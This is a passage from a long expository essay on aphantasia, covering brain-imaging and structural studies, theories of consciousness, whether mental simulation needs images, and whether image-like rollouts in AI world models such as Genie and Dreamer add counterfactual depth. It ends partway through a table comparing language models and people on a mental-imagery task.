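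His argument draws partly on patients who can still form mental images after damage to the early visual cortex. Dijkstra accepts that they can, but suggests that their images may lack fine detail. In her view, the early visual cortex takes part only when people imagine details, and they often don't. When people in one study imagined someone knocking a ball off a table, most left out basic features such as the ball's colour. She also notes that in people with more vivid imagery, activity patterns in the early visual cortex during imagery tend to be more like those during seeing.

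Both positions allow someone to have a rough image without V1, but they disagree about whether vivid, detailed images require it. Careful tests of patients with damage to V1 could help settle that. If Bartolomeo is right, Chang's failure to find a perception-like pattern in V1 is weak evidence about whether people with aphantasia have images, since typical imagers wouldn't need such a pattern either.

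Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual mental imagery in typical imagers and in aphantasia*, studied the wider network with a 7-tesla scanner, whose powerful magnet allows it to record activity at a scale of millimetres. In people with aphantasia, high-level visual areas were as active as usual during imagery tasks, but activity in the fusiform imagery node was less closely linked to activity in parts of the left frontal lobe. This suggests either that the output of the visual areas doesn't reach the frontal systems or that the frontal systems fail to direct the visual areas. A correlation between two regions can't show which is happening.

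The same study found less overlap between the patterns for seeing and imagining in high-level visual areas. Liu and Bartolomeo interpret aphantasia as a failure to access visual representations, but if an ordinary image were present in the visual cortex and merely inaccessible, its pattern should overlap with the pattern for seeing as much as usual. The reduced overlap suggests that the image itself is weaker or different, though poor communication with the frontal lobe could be the cause.

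### Differences in brain structure

*Congenital aphantasia reveals frontotemporal and cingulate structural alterations* (Takamura, Delsanti and colleagues, *eLife*, July 2026) examined whether the disconnection has an anatomical basis. The team scanned 18 people with lifelong aphantasia, who averaged 17 on the VVIQ, and 18 typical imagers, who averaged 64. They measured the thickness of the cortex and traced the brain's nerve fibres from the movement of water within it.

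People with aphantasia had a thinner area of left frontal cortex and several differences in pathways that link the frontal and temporal lobes or run along the middle of the brain. There were no detectable differences in early visual cortex or the main visual pathways. Takamura's team conclude that aphantasia lies in the systems that give people conscious access to images rather than in the visual representations themselves.

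*eLife*'s public reviews are more cautious. The editors call the study valuable but its evidence incomplete. One reviewer points out that the same frontal systems may help generate images on purpose, so the findings fit a failure to form images just as well as a failure to access them. Another notes that the team ran four searches for differences on the same 36 people without correcting for the number of searches. Failing to find a difference in the visual pathways also doesn't prove there is none.

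These criticisms are fair. Another difficulty is that the direct nerve connections of the fusiform imagery node did not differ between the groups, and the team found no direct connection between the node and the frontal region where Liu had found weaker links. Any disconnection must therefore involve an indirect route, or a difference in how the regions work together rather than in their wiring. Ten of the people with aphantasia had also taken part in Liu's study, so the two studies aren't fully independent evidence for a frontal cause.

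In a provisional reply, Takamura's team say they will discuss two forthcoming papers. One reports brain injuries that separate visual imagery from V1, and the other reports that people with aphantasia can move their eyes like typical imagers while mentally exploring a map. Both findings would fit the team's account, but such eye movements would also be expected from someone with spared spatial imagery.

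### What theories of consciousness predict

If people with aphantasia do have unconscious images, their brains contain most of what an image needs, but they don't experience it. Comparing them with typical imagers might then reveal what makes an image conscious. Three groups of theories explain this differently.

Local recurrency theory holds that visual experience arises from loops of activity within the visual cortex, in which later areas send signals back to earlier ones. Kozuch explains in *A new low* that, on this theory, such loops are necessary and sufficient for visual experience, given certain background conditions. Global workspace theory requires the visual information to spread through a wider network, so that the person can use it for reasoning, speech and deliberate action. Higher-order theories require the brain to represent itself as being in the visual state, so without this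 further representation, a person could have a detailed visual representation of a cat but experience nothing.

| Theory | What people with aphantasia should lack | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Local recurrency | Image-producing loops in the visual cortex | The usual loops and a perception-like pattern, without experience |
| Global workspace | Wide sharing of the image | An image that people use freely in reasoning, without experience |
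| Higher-order | A representation of themselves as having the image | An unexperienced image, with this further representation intact |

Chang's study found activity in V1 without experience, which is often taken as a challenge to local theories. But local recurrency theory doesn't claim that all activity in V1 is conscious, so its supporters could say that the activity was not perception-like, or that it involved signals coming down from higher areas without the loops that the theory says consciousness requires. Functional MRI is too slow to show such loops. Horikawa's finding is potentially more of a problem for the theory, since the patterns he found do resemble those for seeing.

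The weaker frontal links that Liu found in people with aphantasia fit both global workspace and higher-order theories. Dijkstra suggests that patterns in early visual cortex may need to connect with frontal and parietal representations before people become aware of them, as higher-order theories propose. But if the frontal lobe failed to start the image, the links would be weaker for a reason unrelated to consciousness.

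Blank access would be a particular problem for global workspace theory, which ties experience closely to access. If someone could inspect an unconscious image, reason about it and report its details at will, the theory would wrongly predict that they experienced it. Its defenders could answer that in people with aphantasia, the image stays within the visual system and only the result, such as the fact that one vegetable is darker than another, becomes available to the rest of the brain.

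Confidence may help test higher-order theories, since a person whose brain misrepresents its own visual states might be poor at judging when their answers are right. Michel and colleagues cite preliminary evidence of this in aphantasia, but it comes from one woman, whom Nanay also discusses. Her confidence was about normal on average, but that does not show whether she was more confident on the trials she got right than on those she got wrong. A larger study would have to measure that difference.

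All of these comparisons depend on first finding an image in the brain. If people with aphantasia never form one, every theory predicts that they will experience no image, so their reports can't help us choose between the theories. A useful experiment would begin by training a decoder on brain activity recorded while participants look at shapes, then test whether it can identify the same shapes when they try to imagine them. On each trial, participants would use the imagined shape to answer a question and say how confident they were. The researchers would analyse early and high-level visual areas separately.

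Suppose the decoder succeeded in some people who reported no image, and they answered more accurately when the pattern was clearer. Researchers could then briefly disrupt the visual cortex, for example with magnetic stimulation, to test whether these people needed the pattern to answer. If they did, that would be good evidence of an unconscious image. Recordings of electrical or magnetic activity, which can track changes within a fraction of a second, could show whether signals were looping within the visual cortex or spreading to the frontal lobe.

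Michel's team suggest another test, borrowed from blindsight research. Researchers could ask people whether a room they had seen contained a red chair, and also show them two chairs and ask which one had been there. Some patients with blindsight do better at choosing between two options than their yes-or-no answers would predict. If people with aphantasia showed the same gap for visual details, and typical imagers didn't, the details would be in memory even though people weren't aware of them. That would support part of the analogy with blindsight, but researchers would still need a decoder to show whether those details took the form of an image.

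## Can a simulation run without images?

Aphantasia bears on an old question about thought, which is whether a mind can simulate an absent situation without images. If people with aphantasia have unconscious images, they may plan much as other people do without noticing the images, but if they have no images of any kind, they must work out what would happen next in some other way.

Simulation means using an internal model to work through, step by step, how an absent situation would unfold. Suppose someone is about to carry a full tray through a door that opens towards them. They realise they will have no hand free for the handle, so they put the tray down and prop the door open first. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so they must have worked out the problem from what they know about trays, hands and doors. Many people would say they pictured it, but a person with aphantasia may prop the door open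 just as promptly and report simply knowing that they would need a free hand.

### Three meanings of "imageless"

A simulation could be imageless in three ways:

- **No experienced image.** The person is not aware of anything like seeing the situation.
- **No sensory format.** Nothing in the person's brain represents the situation in the way that perception would.
- **No appearances.** Nothing in the person's thinking concerns how things would look, such as their colour or brightness.

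The table shows how these can come apart when someone thinks about walking home in the rain.

| What happens | Experienced image? | Sensory format? | Appearances? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They picture a dark, shining street | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Their visual cortex represents the street much as in seeing, but they are aware of no picture | No | Yes | Yes |
| They know that the street will be dark and shining, without any picture of it | No | No | Yes |
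| They think only that they will get wet | No | No | No |

In 1970, the psychologist Ulric Neisser distinguished imagery as an experience from imagery as a process. Neisser did so partly because, as Phillips recounts, he had found that people's memory for geometric patterns was unrelated to how vivid they said their images were. VVIQ scores concern only the experience. A score of 16 is good evidence that someone experiences no visual image, but it doesn't show what format their thoughts take.

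### Do mental images depict or describe?

Stephen Kosslyn and Zenon Pylyshyn, who disagreed about the imagined-map experiments, argued for decades about the format in which the mind represents the information behind mental images. Both accepted that people have experiences they call images.

Kosslyn held that mental images are depictions: each part of the image stands for a part of the scene, and distances in the image correspond to distances in the scene. He compared a mental image to a picture that a computer generates on a screen from stored data. In his account, the mind can then scan, enlarge or rotate the image. This would explain why people took longer to scan mentally between landmarks that were further apart.

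Pylyshyn held that the mind thinks in descriptions, combining symbols by rules much as people combine words into sentences. A limited stock of symbols can then produce an unlimited number of thoughts, and anyone who can think that the cup is left of the plate can also think that the plate is left of the cup. Since the mind needs such symbols anyway, Pylyshyn saw no reason to add pictures. To explain the map results, he argued that people take longer to imagine scanning longer distances because they know that real scanning would take longer.

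Descriptions can leave out more than depictions can. A drawing of a cup and a plate has to show some distance between them, but the description "the cup is left of the plate" can leave it out. Pylyshyn argued that the mistakes people make when reproducing something they have seen, particularly when they are children, look more like gaps in a description than faults in a picture.

Neither side won. Researchers who reported vivid images were more likely to agree with Kosslyn, which is some evidence that their own imagery influenced their views.

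Most people in the original experiments presumably reported images, so the researchers could not easily tell which results depended on experiencing them. Studies of aphantasia can help, and they give each side some support. People who report no images succeed at mental rotation and similar tasks, as Pylyshyn would expect. Phillips also quotes a review in which Nigel Thomas found that people blind from birth show all the main effects that psychologists had attributed to visual images, including scanning and mental rotation effects. These effects therefore cannot require anything specifically visual, although a blind person might still use a depictive layout learned by touch.

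Kosslyn's side can cite differences between typical imagers and people with aphantasia. Typical imagers' pupils narrow when they imagine a white triangle, but knowing that the triangle is white doesn't seem to narrow the pupils of people with aphantasia. Typical imagers therefore seem to use a format that is closer to perception than a description is. Perhaps both formats exist, and people differ in which ones they can use.

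### An argument from aphantasia

A simple argument leads from aphantasia to imageless simulation:

1. People with aphantasia foresee the consequences of actions.
2. Foreseeing consequences is simulation.
3. People with aphantasia have no images.
4. So simulation can be imageless.

There is good evidence that people with aphantasia foresee consequences, at least in simple situations such as the coloured-ball puzzle, where they can plan several moves ahead. They also seem able to follow events they are not witnessing. Phillips notes that Wicken and colleagues, in their study of frightening stories, had participants summarise what they had read and excluded trials on which they could not. The flat skin responses therefore came from people who had understood the story.

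People with aphantasia describe imagined future events in less detail, but Phillips thinks this may be because they are more cautious about what they report, rather than because they foresee less. In the drawing study, they added far fewer objects that had not been in the photographs. He takes this as a sign that they need to be more confident before including anything, which would also lead them to leave out some things they remembered.

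Not all foresight is simulation. Someone who knows that a shop closes at six can foresee that it will be shut at seven without simulating anything. The argument requires only that people with aphantasia sometimes foresee things by simulating them.

### If the images are unconscious

Nanay would say that at least some people with aphantasia do have images. His definition of imagery doesn't require experience, and it includes dreams, the brain's filling in of the blind spot in each eye, and some expectations about what is about to appear. Someone waiting for a door to open might therefore have an image of the corridor behind it without knowing it. Nanay sees this breadth as an advantage because it lets him explain many different phenomena in the same way. But it also means that people can't show that they simulate without images by describing their own experience. Researchers would have to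 show that the person's early visual cortex contributed no imagery in this broad sense.

Proponents of unconscious imagery have not shown that people with aphantasia form unconscious images, and the brain activity that decoders pick up in these people doesn't settle whether they do. Phillips finds Nanay's answer to the binocular rivalry results arbitrary, because it doesn't explain why images formed on purpose should affect rivalry in typical imagers but not in people with aphantasia. This objection makes unconscious images less likely to be the general explanation but doesn't rule them out.

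People with aphantasia might also have conscious images that are too faint or strange for them to report. Some researchers think something similar happens in blindsight: patients have severely degraded conscious vision but say they see nothing because it falls short of what they would call seeing. Phillips thinks similar caution may lead people to answer "no image at all" when they have some imagery. If he is right, some people who score 16 may still experience images when they simulate.

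However, many people with aphantasia can compare their visual imagery with their imagery in another sense. Phillips can imagine sounds reasonably vividly, and he reports that he lacks something visually that he has for sound. His report would be wrong only if he judged his imagery well in one sense and poorly in the other. He and people like him are more likely to be right that they experience no picture, although they might still overlook something less like seeing.

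### If foresight is only inference

Another objection is that people with aphantasia really have no images but don't simulate either. They may instead work out what will happen from facts they already know.

The difference between simulating and applying a rule is easiest to see in a problem that people can solve either way. Suppose the gear at the left end of a row of seven meshed gears turns clockwise, and the problem is to work out which way the gear at the right end turns. Someone can simulate the motion, following it from gear to gear as it alternates between clockwise and anticlockwise, and correctly conclude that the last gear turns clockwise. Someone else may know that every second gear turns the same way and give the same answer at once, without simulating anything.

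Response times can help distinguish the two methods. Following the motion should take longer for a row of 17 gears than for a row of seven, while applying the rule should take about the same time for both. In the ball puzzle, people with aphantasia took longer when a problem needed more moves, so they were probably working through the moves and not just recalling an answer.

A chain of inferences drawn in words can be a simulation, although the objector could deny this. Suppose someone has £1,000 in the bank and spends £300 a month more than they earn. They work out that they will have £700 after one month, £400 after two and £100 after three. In the fourth month they will be overdrawn, and the bank will charge a fee that adds to the debt they carry into the fifth. Each month's result is the starting point for the next, and the person discovers a problem they hadn't known about. This is a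 simulation of their finances, even though every step is an inference and none requires a mental image.

Thinking through a situation counts as simulation if the person keeps a model of the situation and updates it as events unfold. Inference from a single stored fact, such as a shop's closing time, doesn't meet this condition, but a series of inferences can. Some philosophers use "simulation" more narrowly, to mean running the processes of perception without anything to perceive. That definition requires a simulation to have a sensory format, so the argument from aphantasia would fail, but only because of how they define the word.

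The objection does show that successful foresight is weak evidence of simulation. People often know a relevant fact or rule that they could use instead, and researchers rarely check whether they did. In the experiment on unlearning a fear, for example, participants with aphantasia may have thought about the bauble without simulating any event.

### If spatial imagery remains

Phillips has a different reason to doubt that these simulations are imageless. If people with aphantasia keep spatial imagery, they may solve the ball puzzle by moving something in their minds. He suggests that a person could imagine shifting each ball with a different finger and remember its colour in some non-visual form, perhaps as a word. The simulation would then combine an image of the layout with a description of the colours.

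Phillips also thinks this spatial imagery is conscious, because people with aphantasia report it when asked. If he is right, they simulate with a conscious sense of where things are but no conscious picture of how things would look.

Imagery that does not show how things look could still be depictive in Kosslyn's sense if distances in the representation corresponded to distances in the scene. A raised map for blind travellers has this property, and they can use it without knowing how the streets look. Someone with aphantasia could therefore lack visual appearances but still have much of what Kosslyn meant by an image.

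Imagined sounds, touches and movements may help too. Phillips cites a large survey by Dawes and colleagues in which only about 24% of people with aphantasia reported no imagery in any sense. The others might simulate a conversation by imagining how it would sound, or carrying a sofa upstairs by imagining how it would feel.

To test whether people can simulate without any imagery, researchers would need participants who lack both object and spatial imagery and preferably report none in other senses. Such people are rare, and Palermo's survey found only one with both deficits. Researchers would also need problems in which layout is irrelevant, such as the bank balance, or predicting who will have heard a secret by Friday if each person tells only certain friends. If these participants solved long problems as accurately as other people, and took longer with each added step, that would be good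 evidence of simulation without imagery.

Until then, the argument from aphantasia supports only the claim that people can simulate without experiencing a picture of how things would look. The bank balance example shows that a simulation could also be imageless in the sense of having no sensory format and no appearances, since a person can run it entirely in figures. But we don't know whether people with aphantasia simulate without a sensory format or appearances when they solve a puzzle or work out how to get a tray through a door.

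### Creatures that model possible futures

Some theorists think that modelling possible futures is what distinguishes conscious or thinking creatures from other living things. If they are right and such modelling requires images, a creature without images might not count as conscious or thinking.

Their theories start from the idea of a generative model, a model of how hidden causes produce observations. It specifies how likely each cause is and how likely each observation is given that cause. A simple one might specify how often it rains and how often the pavement gets wet when it does. Someone can use this model to infer from a wet pavement that it has probably rained, or to predict a wet pavement after hearing that rain is coming.

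Temporal depth is how far a model extends into the past and future. Counterfactual depth is how many alternative courses of action a system compares in its model, and how far ahead it follows them. The number of alternatives grows quickly, so with two options at every step, there are two courses of action after one step, eight after three and 1,024 after ten.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston connects these ideas to consciousness in *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018). He argues that all living things resist falling apart by staying within a limited range of states, and that this amounts to avoiding surprise. Surprise here is a mathematical measure of how improbable an observation is under the creature's model, not a feeling. A virus also avoids surprise in this sense, so avoiding surprise cannot be enough for consciousness.

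Friston argues that conscious creatures also minimise the surprise they expect from their future actions. Because an action's consequences come after it, a creature needs a model of the future to take them into account. The further ahead the model extends, the more possible outcomes it contains, and the creature has to select one course of action. On his account, this process resembles natural selection, except that a conscious creature tries out the alternatives within itself rather than through real organisms, some of which die.

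As evidence, Friston notes that people who are barely conscious respond only by reflex, as if they had no model extending beyond the present. He also mentions that researchers test for consciousness in unresponsive patients by asking them to imagine an activity such as playing tennis. Aphantasia suggests some caution about such tests, because a patient whose aphantasia extends to imagined movement might be conscious and understand the request without producing the expected brain activity.

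Friston's proposal is still speculative. He writes that it remains to be seen whether the distinction between surprise and expected surprise is useful. A later review, *Bayesian theories of consciousness*, describes the explanations built on temporal and counterfactual depth as preliminary because they don't yet detail how a brain would carry them out. Another review, *What Is Consciousness?*, adds that the model must be deep enough for the organism to model itself. None of these works gives a number of steps or options at which consciousness would begin.

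In *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020) make a more modest claim. They use counterfactual depth to mark where cognition begins and leave consciousness aside. They explain their criterion with three versions of an imaginary bacterium that feeds on nutrients in the water around it.

The simplest version can only keep swimming or tumble in a random new direction. It swims on while its receptors pick up more nutrient than before and tumbles when they pick up less. It has no record of where it has been and cannot anticipate what comes next.

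A more elaborate version has an internal clock, so it can slow down before the night turns cold, even if the evening is still warm. But it follows the same routine every day and cannot compare that routine with another. If its surroundings changed suddenly, it would take a long time to adjust, as a traveller's body clock does after a long flight.

The most sophisticated version can compare what would happen if it acted differently. If sunlight dries up the nutrient, for example, the bacterium could work out what tumbling would do in sunny water and in shady water, judge which of the two is more like its present surroundings, and then decide whether to risk a new direction. Only this version would count as having cognition. Corcoran and colleagues don't claim that real bacteria can do this, but they would accept that a bacterium thinks if experiments showed that it could do this.

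Corcoran's team describe this kind of comparison as simulating the sensory states that the organism would observe if it acted in a certain way. This doesn't require images, because they use "sensory state" for the state of anything that responds to the outside world, including a channel in a cell's membrane. The imaginary bacterium has no eyes and nothing to picture, and it has to predict only how many of its receptors will catch a nutrient molecule. They also say that thinking about alternatives need not resemble language, so their criterion doesn't favour Pylyshyn's view either.

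### Deciding whether to take an umbrella

In these theories, a creature compares its options by their expected free energy, an estimate of the surprise each would bring. Lower is better. Corcoran and colleagues explain that it has two parts:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the outcomes the creature predicts differ from those it prefers. Ambiguity measures how uncertain the outcome would remain even if the creature knew the state of the world.

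Suppose someone is deciding whether to take an umbrella, and the only outcomes are arriving dry and arriving wet. The theory expresses preferences as probabilities, so let this person's preference be 0.9 for dry and 0.1 for wet. They predict a 0.95 chance of arriving dry with the umbrella and a 0.5 chance without it. To calculate the risk of an option, take each outcome in turn, divide its predicted probability by its preferred one, take the natural logarithm and multiply by the predicted probability. Then add the results:

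risk of taking it = 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.9) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.017

risk of leaving it = 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.511

The unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms. Taking the umbrella carries much less risk because its predicted outcomes are much closer to the preferred ones.

The ambiguity depends on why the outcomes are uncertain. Suppose there is a 0.5 chance of rain. Without an umbrella, the person will get wet if it rains and stay dry if it doesn't. The weather determines the outcome, so the ambiguity is zero. With an umbrella, they will stay dry in dry weather, but in rain the wind gives them a 0.1 chance of getting wet. This uncertainty is about 0.325 nats when it rains, and it rains half the time, so the ambiguity is about 0.163 nats.

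| | Taking the umbrella | Leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of arriving dry | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Risk | 0.017 | 0.511 |
| Ambiguity | 0.163 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.18 | 0.51 |

The umbrella is still the better choice, though by less than the risks alone would suggest.

Oddly, the formula gives an umbrella that guaranteed a dry arrival a risk of about 0.105, higher than the ordinary one's. Risk measures how far the predictions are from the preferences, and a preference of 0.9 for dry leaves 0.1 for getting wet. Someone who cared only about staying dry would need a preference much closer to 1.

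"Dry" and "wet" are labels with probabilities attached. Replacing them with "A" and "B", or adding a picture of a rainy street, wouldn't change the results. The calculation needs predicted observations, but they don't have to be images. A person with aphantasia could therefore have as much counterfactual depth as anyone else, if they could predict the outcomes of as many options over as many steps.

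This doesn't show that people make such calculations. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge that a creature can behave as if it were minimising free energy without computing it. The example also doesn't explain how the person arrived at a 0.95 chance of staying dry. Someone who had often walked home in the rain could estimate it from experience, but someone with a torn umbrella on an unfamiliar, windy street might have to work out where the water would come in, and a detailed image might help. Imagery could therefore improve the predictions even though the formula for comparing them has no term for imagery.

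But detail also has drawbacks. Corcoran's team argue that the best model is the simplest one that does the job. If several nutrients feed a bacterium equally well, the machinery to tell them apart would use energy without any benefit. Similarly, someone who only wants to stay dry doesn't need to represent the colour of the puddles. Phillips cites a study in which people who rated their object imagery more highly tended to do worse at working out how a folded sheet of paper would look when unfolded. The correlation fits the idea that more visual detail isn't always useful, though it doesn't show that detailed images caused the worse performance.

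### What a label leaves out

The neuroscientist Anil Seth's work on perception gives the best reason to think that sensory detail matters for more than accurate predictions. In *A predictive processing theory of sensorimotor contingencies* (2014), Seth tries to explain perceptual presence, which is how objects normally seem real and part of the world. An experience can lack presence, as in synaesthesia, where someone may experience red whenever they read the letter A without taking the red to be a real feature of the page.

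*Counter-factual mathematics of counterfactual predictive models* (Otworowska, Kwisthout and van Rooij, 2014) describes Seth's proposal that the brain predicts how its sensory input would change if the person acted in various ways. Someone looking at a mug could lean to the left and see more of the handle, or pick it up and feel its weight. A model that covers many such possibilities is counterfactually rich. In his blog summary, *Predictive processing, sensorimotor theory, and perceptual presence*, Seth says this richness explains why ordinary objects seem present and why the colours in synaesthesia don't. When someone with synaesthesia sees a letter as red, moving around the page presumably changes that red in few of the ways that it would change real red ink.

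Someone who thinks sensory detail matters could use this idea against the umbrella example. The label "wet" leaves out everything that would change if the person tilted the umbrella, turned into the wind or stepped round a puddle. A system that worked only with labels might compare many futures and choose well among them without modelling a world it could look at or move around in. If experiencing a world depends on rich sensory predictions, such a system could have great counterfactual depth without experiencing anything.

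This reply is a serious problem for anyone who treats counterfactual depth as sufficient for consciousness, but it doesn't show that planning requires images. Friston points out that Seth may be using "counterfactual" more broadly, to include competing explanations of what a person is sensing now, whereas Friston reserves it for things that have not happened yet. Depth and richness are therefore different measures. A person looking at a mug has rich predictions about the next second or two, while a person working out their bank balance has a model that extends months ahead but has almost no sensory content.

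Ordinary mental images also seem to lack perceptual presence. Someone who pictures an apple, however vividly, doesn't usually take it to be in the room. So if presence is what matters, people with aphantasia lose nothing by planning without pictures. They see the world normally, and nothing in their reports suggests that a mug in front of them seems less real. If Seth is right, their brains make rich sensory predictions whenever they look at something, and they may lack only the ability to make similar predictions about absent things.

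Otworowska's team note that Seth deliberately left the detailed mathematics out of his theory, so it provides no way to calculate how rich a model must be. Di Paolo (2014), in *The worldly constituents of perceptual presence*, argues that Seth puts too much emphasis on the brain. A person's skill at exploring a mug may depend partly on the mug itself, which responds in its own way to every movement. If so, no simulation, with or without images, could fully reproduce perceptual presence, because the object would be missing.

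In people, the same brain sees mugs and works out bank balances, so depth and richness normally occur together. An artificial system could have one without the other, either comparing thousands of futures using only labels or generating a detailed video of just one.

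## Should image-like rollouts count in judging an artificial system's counterfactual depth?

Many artificial systems look ahead with a world model, a learned model of how their surroundings change and what their actions do. Running the model forward produces a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states. Some rollouts are videos, while others are lists of numbers or text.

Counterfactual depth depends partly on how many courses of action a system compares. A long, realistic video may follow only one, even though it can make the system seem to be looking deep into possible futures.

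### Four ways to look ahead

Google DeepMind's Genie models predict video frames. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, October 2026) introduced the latest version, which simulates an interactive world in real time, with sound. A user moves through a scene and types requests, such as a change in the weather, and the model generates what comes next. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans* reports that a scene can stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3, though details can still drift and objects can change.

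Dreamer is a series of agents that learn by practising inside their own world models, which predict compressed internal states. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) describes the parts of the third version. An encoder turns what is on the screen into a compact state, and a sequence model keeps track of what has happened so far. Another part predicts the next state before the next picture arrives, and another predicts the reward. A decoder turns states back into pictures. During training, it tries to reproduce what was on the screen, and the rest of the model learns from its errors what information to keep.

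*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents Dreamer 4 as the first agent to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft by learning only from recorded play. Experienced human players need about 20 minutes to obtain them.

Other systems predict internal states without learning to turn them into images. DeepMind's MuZero, from 2019, planned its moves in Go and chess by predicting rewards, likely moves and how good each position was, but not what the board would look like. Meta's V-JEPA 2 learns from video by predicting internal representations instead of pixels. Its developers then added a predictor that accounts for actions so that the system could plan. One successor, *H-JEPA* (2026), stacks several such models, with the higher ones working on longer timescales.

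*LeWorldModel* (2026), which belongs to the same family, shows how a system can plan with these states. The system converts pictures of the present situation and the goal into internal states, then searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the goal. It carries out the start of its best plan, observes what happens and plans again, a method called model predictive control.

Language models can look ahead in words. A model might write that picking up a tray first would leave no hand free for the door, then consider opening the door first. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in 2026, can break a task into steps in this way. In a DeepMind experiment, Genie 4 then simulated the steps as video.

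### Taking away the decoder

Suppose a delivery robot with a world model like Dreamer's has to choose between a corridor and a kitchen. It simulates two steps along each route. For each step, it predicts a reward and estimates the value of the resulting state, meaning how much reward is likely to follow.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula that Dreamer uses to combine these numbers into a return, a score for an imagined sequence:

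return = reward + γ × [(1 − λ) × value of next state + λ × return from next step]

The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how much weight the imagined steps that follow get relative to the estimated value of the next state. The calculation starts at the last imagined step, using the estimated value of the final state in place of the return beyond it. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 0.95.

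| | Corridor | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted reward at step 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Estimated value after step 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Predicted reward at step 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Estimated value after step 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Return for the route | 1.28 | 1.01 |

For the corridor, the return at step 2 is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. The return at step 1 is 0 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 1.45), or about 1.28. The robot therefore takes the corridor.

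The decoder could draw every state along both routes, but the calculation doesn't use the drawings. If engineers deleted the decoder after training, the returns would still be 1.28 and 1.01, and the robot would still take the corridor. It would still compare two routes over two steps, so the pictures add nothing to its counterfactual depth.

Real Dreamer agents differ from this robot in when they look ahead. During training, they use imagined returns to improve a policy, a learned rule for choosing an action in each state. *LeWorldModel* points out that once trained, such policies act directly and no longer need the world model. The agent may therefore compare many futures while learning but none when it acts, like a commuter who once compared several routes and now takes the best one out of habit.

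The project page for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* has videos of Dreamer 4 practising inside its world model, with the imagined sequences "decoded back into pixel space". They show viewers what the agent practised, but they don't show it weighing options in a real game.

Removing the decoder before training, however, might lead a robot to learn worse internal states and therefore make worse plans. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports what happened when Dreamer's developers stopped either the pictures or the rewards from shaping its internal states. It concludes that Dreamer depends mainly on its world model's unsupervised objective, meaning what it learns without rewards. Reproducing pictures is central to that objective.

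But a system can learn useful states without predicting pictures. Dreamer-CDP learns to predict its own internal representations instead. Its developers trained a separate decoder so that people could see what the states contained, and they kept the decoder from influencing the rest of the system.

Deleting a decoder after training is a little like what happened to MX, who lost his mental images after decades of having them, while training without a decoder is more like lifelong aphantasia. The comparison with MX is loose, because he seems to have changed how he solved some tasks, whereas the robot would make exactly the same calculation as before.

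The robot's internal states might also resemble images in some way. Dreamer 4 represents each Minecraft frame with 256 "spatial tokens", which may preserve some of the screen's layout. Deleting a decoder shows that a planner doesn't need finished pictures, but not that it plans with anything like sentences.

### When a system has to look at its own frames

Suppose a second robot generates a short video of each route. A separate vision model checks both videos for collisions, and the robot takes the route that looks safer. If engineers replaced the frames with blank ones, the robot would have no basis for its choice. Its image-like rollouts count towards its counterfactual depth because it uses them to compare the routes.

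Image-like rollouts don't add counterfactual depth just because they are pictures. If the robot made the same choices using a list of predicted positions, it would be comparing the same routes just as far ahead. A picture is useful here because it contains information about collisions that the robot can't get any other way.

Genie 4 and Gemini together come close to this arrangement. According to kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4*, Gemini 3.8 Flash continuously analyses the generated frames, divides goals into steps and checks whether each step has worked. It revises the plan if a user intervenes or the scene changes, so what happens in the frames can change what Gemini does next.

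Gemini uses the frames mainly to keep track of a single unfolding scene, which doesn't require comparing alternatives. In another demonstration, Genie 4 and Gemini 4 Argon simulated a humanoid robot playing draughts. The Indian Express says the aim was to test robot scenarios in simulation before they happen in the real world. To show counterfactual depth, researchers would have to simulate several moves and find that the robot's choice depended on what the frames showed.

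Genie on its own has an even weaker claim to counterfactual depth. The abstract for NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* says the previous version let users "model counterfactuals" by typing changes to the world, but the users supplied the alternatives and decided what to do with the results. One minute of Genie 3 at 24 frames per second contains 1,440 frames, yet they show only one future if the user makes no changes.

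Generating pictures could still help a planner by revealing a problem nobody thought to ask about. A video of the kitchen route might show a wet floor that a model predicting only distances would miss. DeepMind, as quoted by The Indian Express, sees promise in combining the structured reasoning of language models with the "rich, sensory representation" of pixel-level simulation.

But predicting everything visible can make planning harder. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) compares two versions of a model that steered a simulated point across a flat surface. One version predicted future internal states, and the other predicted future observations, which included unpredictable noise. The first version's advantage in reliability grew as the noise increased and the task required more planning steps. The second version had to try to predict noise that was irrelevant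 to the goal. A robot that predicts the flicker of every kitchen light could have the same problem.

### An imagery test for language models

Language models provide a more direct test of whether a system needs images for a task that seems to require them. In 1989, Finke, Pinker and Farah asked people to imagine simple shapes and change them step by step, such as by turning a capital D 90 degrees to the left and attaching a capital J to the bottom. Many psychologists thought people could recognise the result, an umbrella, only by looking at it in their mind's eye. Finke called such tasks "virtually impossible" without imagery.

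McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave tasks of this kind to language models. They used 12 of the original items and wrote 48 new ones so that the models could not have learned the answers from published work. In one new item, participants imagined two touching lowercase o's, added a third on top and put a v underneath. "Balloons", "flower bouquet" and "ice cream" were all possible answers.

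The models received the instructions as text. For comparison, 100 American adults each listened to recorded instructions for 15 of the 60 items, without drawing anything. Another 376 people rated how well each answer fitted a picture of the intended shape, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely").

McCarty and Morales also rated the answers themselves, partly because the other raters gave high marks to answers such as "bd" that only repeated the letters in the instructions. The final score was the average of the two sets of ratings, so the researchers could have biased the results if they recognised the models' answers.

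| Who or what did the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating pictures | 2.77 |
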